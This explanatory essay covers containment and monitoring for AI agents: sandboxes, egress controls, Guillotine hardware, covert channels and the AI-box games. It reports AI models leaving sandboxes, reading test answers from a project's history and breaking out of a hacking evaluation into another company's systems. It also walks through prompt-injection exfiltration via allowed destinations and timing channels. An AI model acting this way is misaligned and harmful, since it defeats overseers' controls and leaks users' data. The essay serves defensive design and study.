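# Security protocols for AI systems: how containment and monitoring are designed, combined and tested

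## What is a security protocol for an AI system?

A security protocol for an AI system is a written set of rules that sets out what the system may access, what its operators monitor, and who does what when something goes wrong. It is meant to prevent serious harm even if the system misbehaves. Organisations have long written such rules for employees, contractors and ordinary software. AI systems need their own because many now take actions as well as answer questions, and nobody can yet fully predict those actions.

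An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for instance by running code or calling online services. A chatbot asked about a software fault gives advice, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs it, and tries again if the change fails. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise limiting and reversing damage over gains in efficiency. A security protocol is a detailed plan for acting on that assumption.

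### The parts of a protocol

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that carries out an agent's actions. The idea is older than AI agents. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from any resource it isn't authorised to use. An AI agent's model usually runs on machines outside the sandbox. The sandbox is a kind of disposable computer that receives the model's commands, executes them and returns the results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's own sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute the actions a model chooses, such as editing a slide deck.

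Containment, or boxing, is the wider aim of limiting what an AI system can affect, whatever it tries to do. The most familiar means is a sandbox. Another is egress control, a rule enforced outside the agent that limits which external destinations its traffic can reach. A third is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task needs, so an agent that only has to read a database is not given permission to change it. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) add that containment must also protect the records, because if a system can edit its own logs, the people studying it can't know whether those logs show what happened.

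A monitor is a person or program that examines an agent's behaviour and can raise an alarm or block an action. It could be a colleague who reads a proposed change before it goes live, or a second AI model that rates each command for danger. Some monitors check an action before it runs and can prevent it, while others read the logs afterwards and can at most prevent later ones. The simplest kind is a tripwire, a check that raises an alarm or stops the system when a forbidden event occurs, such as an attempt to open a file that no legitimate task requires.

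A security protocol combines containment and monitoring with rules, set in advance, for who responds to an alarm and who may lift a restriction. An alarm has no effect if it reaches nobody with the authority to stop the agent, and a network block will not last long if any engineer may lift it on request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, for example, that system designers or operators, never the agent itself, decide which actions need human approval. They also recommend that a person review any request to delete logs, and that unexpected behaviour trigger an automatic reduction in the agent's permissions.

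Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes with a small protocol of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a sandbox setting determines what Codex can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. By default on a user's own computer, Codex may read files, edit them and run commands inside its working folder without asking. It needs approval to edit files anywhere else or to use the network.

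### Limiting an agent and supervising it

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, is organized around the same contrast between supervision, which means checking what the agent does, and containment, which means restricting what it is able to do. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at first relied on supervision. It asked the user for permission before it wrote files, ran commands or used the network, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic's engineers concluded that people who see many such prompts stop reading them. The approval rate alone cannot prove this, since most of the requests were probably harmless and deserved approval, but a check that almost never changes the outcome is a weak safeguard. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could work freely but had no network access by default, and the number of prompts fell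 by 84%.

Containment works whether or not anyone is watching, and whatever the agent is trying to do. For example, a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it. But containment does not separate good actions from bad ones inside the sandbox. An agent with permission to edit a program can edit it badly, and limits tight enough to rule out all harm would also stop the agent from doing anything useful. Isolation can also make supervision harder. Security teams at Anthropic's corporate customers found that their monitoring software could not detect activity inside the virtual machine that contained one of Anthropic's products.

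Developers also train models to behave well, including by refusing harmful requests and ignoring instructions planted by strangers. Training shapes what a model tends to do but puts no hard limit on what it can do. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures resistance to planted instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. When they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, the success rate rose to 5–6%. This is a strong result, but an agent that reads thousands of documents gives outsiders many attempts.

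In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code an ordinary-looking set of instructions, one of which had the agent send stored cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the legitimate user, so the model had nothing suspicious to detect, and Anthropic's engineers judged that only limits on network access and on which files the agent could read could have stopped it. This is the case for combining training, monitoring and containment. Training makes bad actions rarer, monitors catch some of those that remain, and containment limits the damage the rest can do.

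Developers and governments disagree about how much access that combination justifies. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier. The six agencies, also writing in May 2026, tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Part of the difference is that Anthropic sells agents and has specialists to contain them, while the agencies write for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, many of which have no such specialists.

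### Where the risk comes from

Anthropic's account classifies dangers by where they start. In user misuse, the user directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. A careless user might ask the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command they don't understand. The six agencies describe a malicious case in which an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to also clean up the firewall's logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

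Model misbehaviour covers harmful actions that no one asked for. More capable models do not necessarily reduce this risk, because although they misread situations less often and make fewer obvious errors, they are better at finding ways to reach a goal that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's running time, which might disable security updates because they require restarts.

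External attackers reach the agent through the tools, files and web pages it uses, or attack the software around it directly. They typically use prompt injection, placing instructions in material the agent will read so that it follows them as if they were part of its task.

Other developers categorise the risks slightly differently. OpenAI's *Codex system card* lists harmful requests from users, prompt injection, coding mistakes, and false claims to have completed a task. Anthropic's scheme would count both mistakes and false claims as model misbehaviour, so that category ranges from incompetence to deception. The categories also overlap in practice. In the February exercise, an attacker's instructions reached a well-trained model through an innocent user, and the model carried them out.

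A monitor has to detect different signs depending on whether a harmful action comes from a malicious user, an overeager model or a planted instruction. Containment depends much less on the source. A block on outbound traffic works the same way against all three, which is why Anthropic's engineers recommend designing containment first and shaping the model's behaviour second.

### Why a test can be dangerous

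Testing a model to find out how strong its containment must be can be dangerous. Babcock and colleagues argued in 2016 that the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves". They were writing about artificial general intelligence, and considered a system about as capable as one of the smartest humans. They argued that the first such system will probably be an experiment with faults in it and may surprise its makers, who will learn about its abilities and goals mainly by testing it. For a wide range of possible goals, a system that recognises a test has reason to pass whether or not it has the property being tested, to take control of the test environment, and to gain influence outside it. If it can also find unknown security flaws, it may succeed.

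One illustration is a system trained only to get a high score in a Super Mario game. Human players have already found faults in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number the game's memory can hold. A capable system might do the same, then discover that the software around the game can register an even larger number, and break into the host computer to obtain it. It would not need malice to do this, because its training rewarded higher scores.

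Babcock and colleagues acknowledged that systems of this kind might be many decades away. Ten years later, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills.

A team must decide how strong to make the containment before it knows how capable the system inside will be. One answer is to build for a more capable system than anyone expects. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container that would stay secure even if the system were significantly more intelligent than its makers had anticipated. Another answer is to learn as much as possible before running the system. In January 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, urged developers to forecast a model's abilities in advance and to test for dangerous ones before widespread use inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*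 draws a comparison with research on pathogens and nuclear technology, where strong precautions apply long before there is any product.

Limiting a test as a precaution, though, can cause it to miss problems. Before Anthropic let its staff use the model Claude Mythos Preview as an agent in internal tools, it held the model back for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen kinds of check. The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The company reported in April 2026 that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The checks missed them partly because a small group of testers cannot produce the variety of situations that a whole company does.

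### Testing a model and using it

Testing and use call for different protocols, because developers often switch safeguards off for a test. If a model refuses to write an attack program, evaluators learn little about whether it could write one. They therefore prefer what *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls a pre-mitigation model, which refuses no request and ideally displays its full abilities. If normal training never produces such a version, developers may make a "helpful-only" model for the purpose. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* distinguishes tests of these models from tests of the finished product, which check whether the safeguards work when someone is trying to defeat them.

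In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI explains that it ran the evaluation without the classifiers (automatic filters) that stop its released models from pursuing high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Without those filters, security depends almost entirely on containment while the model's assigned task is to break into software. In ordinary use, the filters and other safeguards are on, but the agent handles real files and credentials, works for people with varying skills and motives, and reads text from strangers. A protocol written for one of these settings will have gaps in the other.

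### A coding agent that repairs bugs

Suppose a company uses an agent to fix bugs in its repository, the shared store of a program's code and change history. An employee assigns the agent a bug report. The agent reads the report and the relevant code, writes a fix, runs the program's tests, and submits the change for a person to review. To run the tests, it must install packages, which are software components that outsiders write and publish online.

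GitHub, which hosts repositories, offers one such product, Copilot cloud agent, and OpenAI's Codex can do the same work. Both companies publish the dangers they see and the limits they set. GitHub's *Customize the firewall* and OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, for example, describe limits on network access. The table lists what the agent needs and the damage each need makes possible.

| What the agent needs | What it could damage | A limit in an existing product |
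|---|---|---|
| To read bug reports and comments | An outsider's hidden instructions could turn the agent against the company | GitHub withholds comments by people who lack permission to change the repository, and filters out hidden text |
| To read the code and its settings | Private code, passwords and access keys could leak | OpenAI removes configured secrets from its cloud sandbox before the agent starts |
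| To change the code | The agent could add security holes, delete working parts, or weaken the tests so that they pass | GitHub confines the agent to one separate branch of the code, and a person must review and merge the result |
| To run commands | It could destroy files or interfere with other systems | OpenAI runs cloud tasks in isolated containers, away from the user's own machine |
| To install outside packages | Malicious software could come in, and company data could go out by the same connection | GitHub restricts the agent to a list of permitted sites; OpenAI can also block requests that send data |

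The damage need not stay inside the company. A security hole that slips past the reviewer reaches every customer who installs the program.

Packages are the hardest of these needs to reconcile with a sandbox. The agent needs them to check its own work, but fetching them requires an opening to the network. That opening is sizable, since OpenAI's ready-made list of permitted sites for common packages has about seventy entries, including the general domains of Google, Microsoft and GitHub. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase installs the packages with network access, and the agent then works offline by default. That suits a project whose requirements are clear at the start, but an agent cannot get a newer package if it finds halfway through a repair that it needs one. For its internal tests, OpenAI instead used an internal server to supply packages so that the sandboxes never had to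 contact public sites themselves, but in July 2026 that server became the agents' main route to the internet.

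## What can a box prevent, and where does it leak?

The package server that became a route to the internet in July 2026 was an opening OpenAI's engineers had made on purpose. Any useful container needs openings, because an agent has to receive a task and return a result. Its designers must ensure that nothing passes except through the openings they chose, and that they can trust what they learn about the system inside.

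### Six requirements

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed six requirements for a container. They had laboratory tests in mind, but the list also suits the coding agent that repairs bugs.

Most obviously, a container must have no unintended channels. For the coding agent, the intended channels might carry in the bug report and packages from one permitted server, and carry out the proposed change. Anything else that lets the agent affect the outside world, or lets outsiders affect the agent, is a fault in the container.

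The remaining five requirements are mostly about evidence. Logs must be trustworthy, which in practice means storing them where the agent cannot write. Checks must be reliable, meaning they give correct results even if the system is working against them. A program's own tests fail this requirement if the agent that has to pass them can also edit them. Tests must be reproducible, meaning researchers can repeat them and see the same behaviour. Language models' output is usually partly random and public packages change from day to day, so a team that wants to replay a run has to save the random numbers, the package versions and the starting files.

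Secure reset means returning the whole environment to a known earlier state. Deleting the agent's files may not achieve this. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) worry that an advanced system could hide dormant copies of itself in firmware. Firmware is the built-in software of devices such as network cards, and it survives reinstalling the operating system. The sixth requirement is isolation between tests. If one run can leave a message for the next, a system could learn what the testers look for, and the results of repeated tests would no longer be independent evidence.

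Commercial agents are moving away from those last two requirements because users want agents that remember. Anthropic reports that a growing share of what its agents read at start-up comes from earlier sessions, including saved memories, instruction files and the working notes of scheduled tasks. If a planted instruction gets into any of these, the agent loads it every time it starts.

### Sandboxes, virtual machines, air gaps and egress controls

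The kernel is the central program of an operating system. It controls the computer's files, memory and devices, and other programs must go through it to open a file or a network connection. An operating-system sandbox sets the kernel to block most of these requests from one program before that program runs any risky code. This is fast, uses few computing resources, and can stop an agent from changing files outside its folder or contacting the internet. But the confined program still shares a kernel with everything else on the computer, so one flaw in the kernel can expose the whole machine. Anthropic reduces that exposure on its servers with gVisor, software that places a substitute kernel between the program and the real one.

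A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own kernel and files. A program called a hypervisor runs it and divides the physical hardware between it and any other virtual machines. An agent that takes full control of the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has six isolation mechanisms around its virtual machine. The hypervisor side enforces two of them, so those two would hold even if the agent controlled the kernel. The weak points are flaws in the hypervisor, traces that programs leave in shared hardware, and whatever the user deliberately shares with the machine. A shared folder, for instance, can contain a shortcut that points outside it, so the software has to find the shortcut's real target before checking whether access is allowed. A virtual machine also hides activity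 inside it from the owner's security software.

An air gap, or physical disconnection from other networks, rules out remote connections in both directions, but people still have to carry data in and results out. Babcock and colleagues point out that it also does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. An air-gapped system could still falsify its logs or survive a reset, so the air gap addresses mainly the first of the six requirements. An air gap also rules out most of what companies now use agents for.

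Egress controls are the compromise for agents that need some network access. A firewall or a proxy (a program that relays traffic) compares each outgoing connection with a list of permitted destinations and blocks the rest. This stops an agent from sending passwords to an unlisted server, even if the agent has been fooled into trying. The firewall or proxy typically does not examine the purpose of a connection to a permitted server.

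Any of these tools can have bugs, so Babcock and colleagues recommend combining different kinds. Two operating-system sandboxes may depend on the same kernel, so one kernel flaw could defeat both, whereas a sandbox inside a virtual machine behind a firewall forces an attacker to find several unrelated flaws. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock's group searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they checked had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. Those results are too old to describe today's versions. In Anthropic's more recent experience, the failures came from parts its own engineers had built around the standard hypervisors and sandboxing tools. The standard tools themselves, which have been attacked and repaired for years, held across its products. But their record against past attackers and models is weaker evidence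 about a model that can find new flaws faster than people can fix them.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

How much containment a team will put up with depends on what it costs them. Babcock and colleagues therefore divide containment into three grades.

Light containment, such as firewalls, software sandboxes and virtual machines, is simple and convenient enough for researchers who do not expect to build anything dangerous. Its main use is to keep a system from escaping before its makers notice they have made a breakthrough.

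Medium containment adds measures whose cost a responsible team could accept while competing with others, such as specialised hardware, wiping between runs anything the system has learned about its researchers, and outside supervisors whom the team tests with varied drills. The total cost should stay within the same order of magnitude as that of working without containment.

Heavy containment is for a system assumed to be capable of any theoretically possible attack. It requires strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing can get around it, however much it reduces the system's usefulness. One example is to run the whole system in encrypted form, using a technique that allows calculation on data without decrypting it. Another is to let the system give only a few yes-or-no answers.

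Babcock and colleagues predicted that competition would make heavy containment impractical for most developers, and the products of 2026 fit that prediction. The sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls around commercial agents all count as light containment under this classification. Babcock and colleagues thought light containment was unlikely to suffice for a superintelligent system but could reduce the risk from weaker ones, which is closer to what those products have to do.

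### Guillotine, a computer designed as a container

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the software it supervises. It leaves traces in shared parts of the chip, such as the caches that hold recently used data, and a program can sometimes use those traces to infer what the hypervisor was doing. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes hardware that avoids this by physically separating the hypervisor from the software it supervises.

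In one design, the AI model runs on "model cores" and the hypervisor runs on "hypervisor cores" with separate memory. No wiring connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or switch it off, but model cores have no control over hypervisor cores. To use a network, a disk or a graphics processor, a model core writes a request into a small shared area of memory and signals a hypervisor core, which inspects the request and passes it to the device if it is reasonable. The hypervisor can therefore record or block every input and output.

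A normal agent sandbox confines only the commands a model issues, while Guillotine confines the model itself. To prevent the model from improving itself, Mickens and colleagues also lock the memory of the cores that run it, so it cannot create new executable code there. A coding agent would therefore need another contained machine to run the programs it writes.

The design has six levels of isolation:

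| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model works normally through the supervised connections |
| Probation | The operators restrict some connections or record more |
| Severed | The model loses all connections but stays powered, so that people can examine it |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the cables reversibly |
| Decapitation | Machinery damages the cables, so someone must replace them before a restart |
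| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

Seven administrators share control of the system. Any three can move it to a stricter level, but moving it to a looser one takes five. An attacker trying to free the model by persuasion would therefore have to win over five administrators. Blocking tighter restrictions would also take five, since any three honest administrators can impose them. However, three mistaken or malicious administrators can shut down a system that is behaving well. The hypervisor software can tighten restrictions on its own but never loosen them, and if it loses contact with the control console, the system goes offline.

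Mickens and colleagues describe the design of Guillotine but report no working hardware, no attempts to break it and no measurement of how much it would slow a model down. The slowdown could be serious, because graphics processors do most of the computation in running a large model and every request to them would pass through the hypervisor. The paper explains in detail how Guillotine would cut a model off, but the decision to do so depends on a misbehaviour detector whose workings the paper does not specify.

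### Anthropic's three arrangements

Companies that already sell agents have to use existing hardware, and they choose their containment partly to suit their customers. Anthropic's three main products each use a different form of containment.

| | Temporary container (claude.ai) | Sandbox with human approval (Claude Code) | Local virtual machine (Claude Cowork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | On Anthropic's servers | Directly on the user's computer | In a virtual machine on the user's computer |
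| What the agent can change | Files in the container, which last for one session | Files in the working folder | Files in folders the user has shared for editing |
| What the user must judge | Nothing about individual commands | Whether to approve commands that need an exception | Which folders to share |
| Main drawback | No access to the user's own files | Depends on an attentive and knowledgeable user | Takes longer to start and uses more of the computer |

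The temporary container limits damage to the user the most. Anthropic's main concern there was conventional server security, which meant protecting its own systems and keeping customers apart from one another. But the agent cannot work in the user's own folders or keep a workspace for later.

Claude Code needs those folders. Its typical user is a software developer who can understand what a command would do, so it made sense for the agent to ask for permission. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for problems instead of checking each step, which gets harder as the agent's commands become longer and more complicated.

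The sandbox around Claude Code protects only against what happens after it is in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a project before the user agreed to trust that project. Anthropic fixed them by delaying the processing until the user agrees.

Cowork's typical user cannot be expected to judge a technical command, so Anthropic chose a fixed boundary instead of frequent questions. Passwords stay in the host computer's own store. The user can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. In the first version, the entire agent program ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside could grant it an exception. Claude Code has such a component, which decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, and a tired user or a persuasive planted instruction can cause a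 command to run outside the sandbox.

In that first version of Cowork, the agent could not respond to the user if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the program that directs the agent outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. It judged the effect on security to be minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts which files and connections that code can use. Anthropic also moved local connectors, the small programs that link the agent to other software, out of the virtual machine. They now have whatever access the user's computer gives them, so choosing connectors is a security decision.

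### An allowed destination is a set of abilities

Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's own online service to function, so its egress control permitted that destination. A third party then showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on the same service. The egress control let the files through because the address was on its list, so they leaked without anything breaking out of the virtual machine.

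Anthropic's engineers used to think of the list of permitted destinations as a filter. They now think of each entry as a "capability grant", because permission to contact a service is permission to use every function that can be reached there. An online service may let millions of users read documents, store files, send messages and run programs. A rule that names only the service does not distinguish between these functions or between users' accounts. Codex's ready-made list of permitted sites has the same problem.

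Anthropic fixed this by narrowing the rule. A proxy inside the virtual machine now inspects requests to the company's service and passes only those that carry the temporary credential issued to that machine. The check has to happen there because the server can't distinguish the attacker's request from any other customer's. In general, a tight egress rule has to specify the account and the operation as well as the address, and somebody has to update it when the service adds a function.

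Codex has an option to block all uploads, which removes the easiest way to get a file out. Some information still leaks, because a download request reveals to the server which item the agent chose and when it asked.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were working on this difficulty long before AI agents existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The customer can stop the program from reading any other data, but also needs to stop it from passing the confidential data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He noted that a leak is harder to deal with than bad work, because the customer can complain about wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

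He listed ways such a program could leak data. It could store the data until its owner next ran the program, write the data to a file, or send a message. It could also hide information in its bill, which the owner has a right to see. Restricting the bill's format would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but removing it would take much more drastic measures.

In Lampson's most troubling example, a program leaks information without sending an explicit message. It works the computer harder at some moments than at others, and another program on the same computer detects the changes in speed. Lampson called paths like this covert channels, meaning channels that nobody intended for communication. They are noisy and may be very slow, but codes from information theory can carry a message reliably through noise, so any nonzero effect on the computer's performance is enough to leak information.

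Covert channels are difficult to remove because they don't always come from bugs. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper from the research institute SRI, describes them as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. For example, when an operating system shares a processor fairly between two programs, each program can affect the other's speed, and fixing every bug in the system would leave that channel open.

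A covert channel also needs a receiver who knows where to look. In Lampson's example, the receiver is the program's owner, who planned the leak in advance. For an AI agent, it could be an outsider who planted instructions or another copy of the same model. Because of this requirement, covert channels are a less urgent problem for most companies today than an unguarded upload function. They matter more where many agents share hardware or where the secret is short. Guillotine addresses one case by making its hypervisors refuse connections from one another, so that contained models cannot cooperate.

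Lampson noted that a program could be confined by not letting it call any other program, but he considered this total isolation quite impractical. He proposed instead that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the untrusted program must be confined too. OpenAI's package server shows why this rule still matters, because a sandbox that can use a less confined server is only as secure as that server.

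Lampson's rule was that the customer should determine what goes into both covert channels and permitted ones such as the bill. For instance, the customer might specify that the job takes exactly ten minutes, and the operating system would slow the program down or create extra disk activity to match. He acknowledged that this could be inefficient. A more efficient option is to accept some leakage and limit how much information the channel can carry.

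### How much can a few answers carry?

The limit is easy to calculate when the output is a fixed set of choices. Suppose a contained system answers n questions by choosing one of k options each time. There are k possibilities for the first answer, k × k for the first two together, and kⁿ for all n. One bit distinguishes between two possibilities, two bits between four, and in general a choice among N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits. The complete set of answers therefore carries at most

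log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k bits.

With four options, each answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 20 answers carry at most 40 bits. That is enough to pick out one of about 1.1 trillion messages, but it is only five bytes, about the size of a five-letter word in plain text. The limit depends only on the number of distinguishable outputs, so it holds however intelligent the system is. This makes the approach attractive to anyone who has to contain a system they don't understand.

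The calculation assumes, however, that an observer can see only the chosen options. If the system can also choose when to answer, and an observer can distinguish 1,024 different delays, the timing of each answer carries up to another log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Over 20 answers, timing can carry up to 200 bits, five times as much as the answers themselves. Releasing all the answers at a fixed time would apply Lampson's rule and close this channel. Refusing to answer counts as a fifth option and raises the limit for the answers from 40 bits to about 46. Electricity use and other physical effects are also outputs unless they are shielded or masked.

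A secret can also leak over several sessions. A typical encryption key has 128 bits, so 64 four-option answers could carry it, and four sessions of 20 questions allow 80. A limit per session therefore protects a secret only if someone also limits the number of sessions or changes the secret between them.

The number of bits in a message does not measure the harm it can do. When people ask a system whether it is safe to release, a "yes" carries at most one bit, but it could be the most damaging answer the system ever gives. A short message can also stand for a long one if the receiver already has a numbered list of instructions. Limiting the number of bits helps protect long secrets and prevent elaborate persuasion, but people still have to decide what to ask and how far to trust the replies.

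### The person at the boundary

Someone usually has the authority to open a container, and that person can be deceived or persuaded. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tested this in two role-play games. In each, he played a contained AI and talked over a private text channel with a volunteer "gatekeeper" who had said that no argument could persuade him to let it out. The conversation had to last at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the AI stayed contained. Both gatekeepers let it out.

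Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote down afterwards, the AI player cannot offer real money or win by a verbal trick, and the gatekeeper must freely choose to release it. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal what was said. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy because he thought people who read a transcript would tell themselves they wouldn't have fallen for it.

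Later results were mixed. A wiki article on the *AI-box experiment* quotes Yudkowsky's account of three further games, of which he won one and lost two. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage describes losing two games after an earlier win. Tuxedage had chosen those opponents because they bid the most to play.

These games show that some people who were confident they would refuse gave in. They cannot show how often this would happen, because there were very few games, the players were not a random sample, and outsiders cannot check what persuaded the losers. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The gatekeepers also knew that releasing a human being from an imaginary box would hurt no one, and they might have been more stubborn if the danger had been real. But a real gatekeeper might have to hold out for years against a system that could be more persuasive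 than any human player. Anthropic's February 2026 exercise is firmer evidence that people at work can be tricked, but the deceiver was human, and the employee was never openly asked to release anything.

One way to protect the gatekeeper is to limit what a contained system can say. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a protocol for safer confinement and claimed only that it might delay harm from a superintelligent system. Babcock and colleagues describe the strictest version of his restrictions, in which the system answers a small number of yes-or-no questions and a secure process shuffles the answers before anyone sees them. The system cannot make an argument this way, and the shuffling disrupts any message hidden in the order of its answers.

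*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers systems that only answer questions strictly safer than AI systems that can act freely, but warns that people could still fall into traps or come to depend on the answers. The restriction is also useless for most agents. A bug fix of 4,000 characters takes up about 32,000 bits as ordinary text, 800 times as much as the 20 four-option answers, and the agent's purpose is to deliver it. For such agents, limiting what any one person can authorise makes more sense. Guillotine's five votes do this. The first version of Cowork did too, because no component could grant an exception, so nobody could be talked into one.

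### Does mathematics rule out containment?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that perfect containment is impossible in principle. The argument builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

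The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a procedure, *Harm(R, D)*, could always decide correctly whether running program R on input D will harm people. Now take any program T and input I, and write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T stops, carries out an action that harms people. Running T on I causes no harm, because the calculation is cut off from the outside world. The new program therefore harms people if and only if T stops on I. Applying *Harm* to the new program would determine whether T stops on I, for any T and I. Turing proved that no procedure can do that, so *Harm* cannot exist.

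Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They define containment as a strategy that stops the machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. That strategy would need the impossible procedure, so they conclude that containment is also impossible. They accept that approximate methods remain available, with an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but never zero.

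The proof is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that the result concerns a procedure for all possible programs. People can still prove things about particular programs, just as they can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could build an advanced AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That restriction would suit coding agents badly, since their job is to write and run new programs. Proving things about a particular AI is also difficult, because nobody can yet verify a large neural network the way engineers verify a small piece of software.

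Another reply does not depend on understanding the program. Alfonseca and colleagues define a container as something that stops everything harmful and permits everything harmless, but a real container does not have to permit everything harmless. If the two-step program in the proof runs on a computer that has no means of carrying out the harmful action, the program is harmless whether or not T ever stops, so nobody has to predict anything. The proof relies on this when it treats an isolated calculation as safe.

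Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules can be enforced in this way. He considered mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule, using only what it has done so far. Firewalls and most operating-system protections belong to this class. One of his examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The enforcer needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send anything. Enforcing the rule doesn't require predicting what the program would have sent, or whether it would eventually have stopped by itself.

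A rule has to meet three conditions to be enforceable like this. The enforcer must be able to judge each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other possible runs. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make it acceptable. And any violation must become apparent after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, which roughly means that some specified bad thing never happens. Examples include limits on which files a program may open and which operations it may use. Several enforcers can also work together, and the program then has to obey all of their rules.

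An enforcer that watches a single run of a program cannot directly enforce a rule that no secret information may leak. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have produced if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. This is the theoretical side of Lampson's problem. The enforcer can only apply a stricter rule that blocks many harmless actions along with the leaks. The ban on sending messages after reading a file is such a rule, and it would prevent a coding agent from ever submitting its work.

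Even an enforceable rule depends on how well the enforcer covers the system. Schneider requires that the program be unable to alter the enforcer, and that the definition of "send" include every way of sending, even those that may be buried deep in the system. A covert channel that nobody has thought of is outside the definition. The enforcer must also be able to stop the event that would break the rule. Basin et al. (2012) extended Schneider's theory by separating actions that an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe. An enforcer can only observe the passage of time, so it cannot guarantee that a service will respond within ten seconds, although it can detect when the ten seconds are over.

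The impossibility proof therefore does not rule out most practical containment. An egress control can block a program's connection to an unknown server without deciding whether the program is harmful. But designers must describe the forbidden actions in advance, in terms the enforcer can recognise, and some harm cannot be described that way. For example, a coding agent uses the same permitted operation to submit a repair with a security hole as it does to submit a sound one.

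## What can a monitor catch, and how quickly?

A sound repair and a sabotaged one leave the container by the same route, so a monitor has to tell them apart. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. That evidence ranges from network traffic to the numbers inside the model.

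### Network traffic, host activity and credentials

Conventional security monitoring does not rely on anything an agent writes about itself. A network monitor records which machines exchange data, when, and how much. If the agent that repairs bugs normally contacts one package server and suddenly tries to reach two hundred other machines, the change is easy to spot. But encryption usually hides the contents of the traffic, and the monitor does not record why the agent made a connection.

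On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, a security tool raised an alert about unusual traffic inside the research network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the traffic to an evaluation of hacking skills, and that the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The tool worked, but its alert was probably easy to explain away because agents in a hacking test are supposed to act like hackers.

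A host monitor runs on the computer and records which programs start, which files they open and which accounts they create. It can detect damage that produces no network traffic, such as a mass deletion of files. It cannot record this activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from the virtual machine afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

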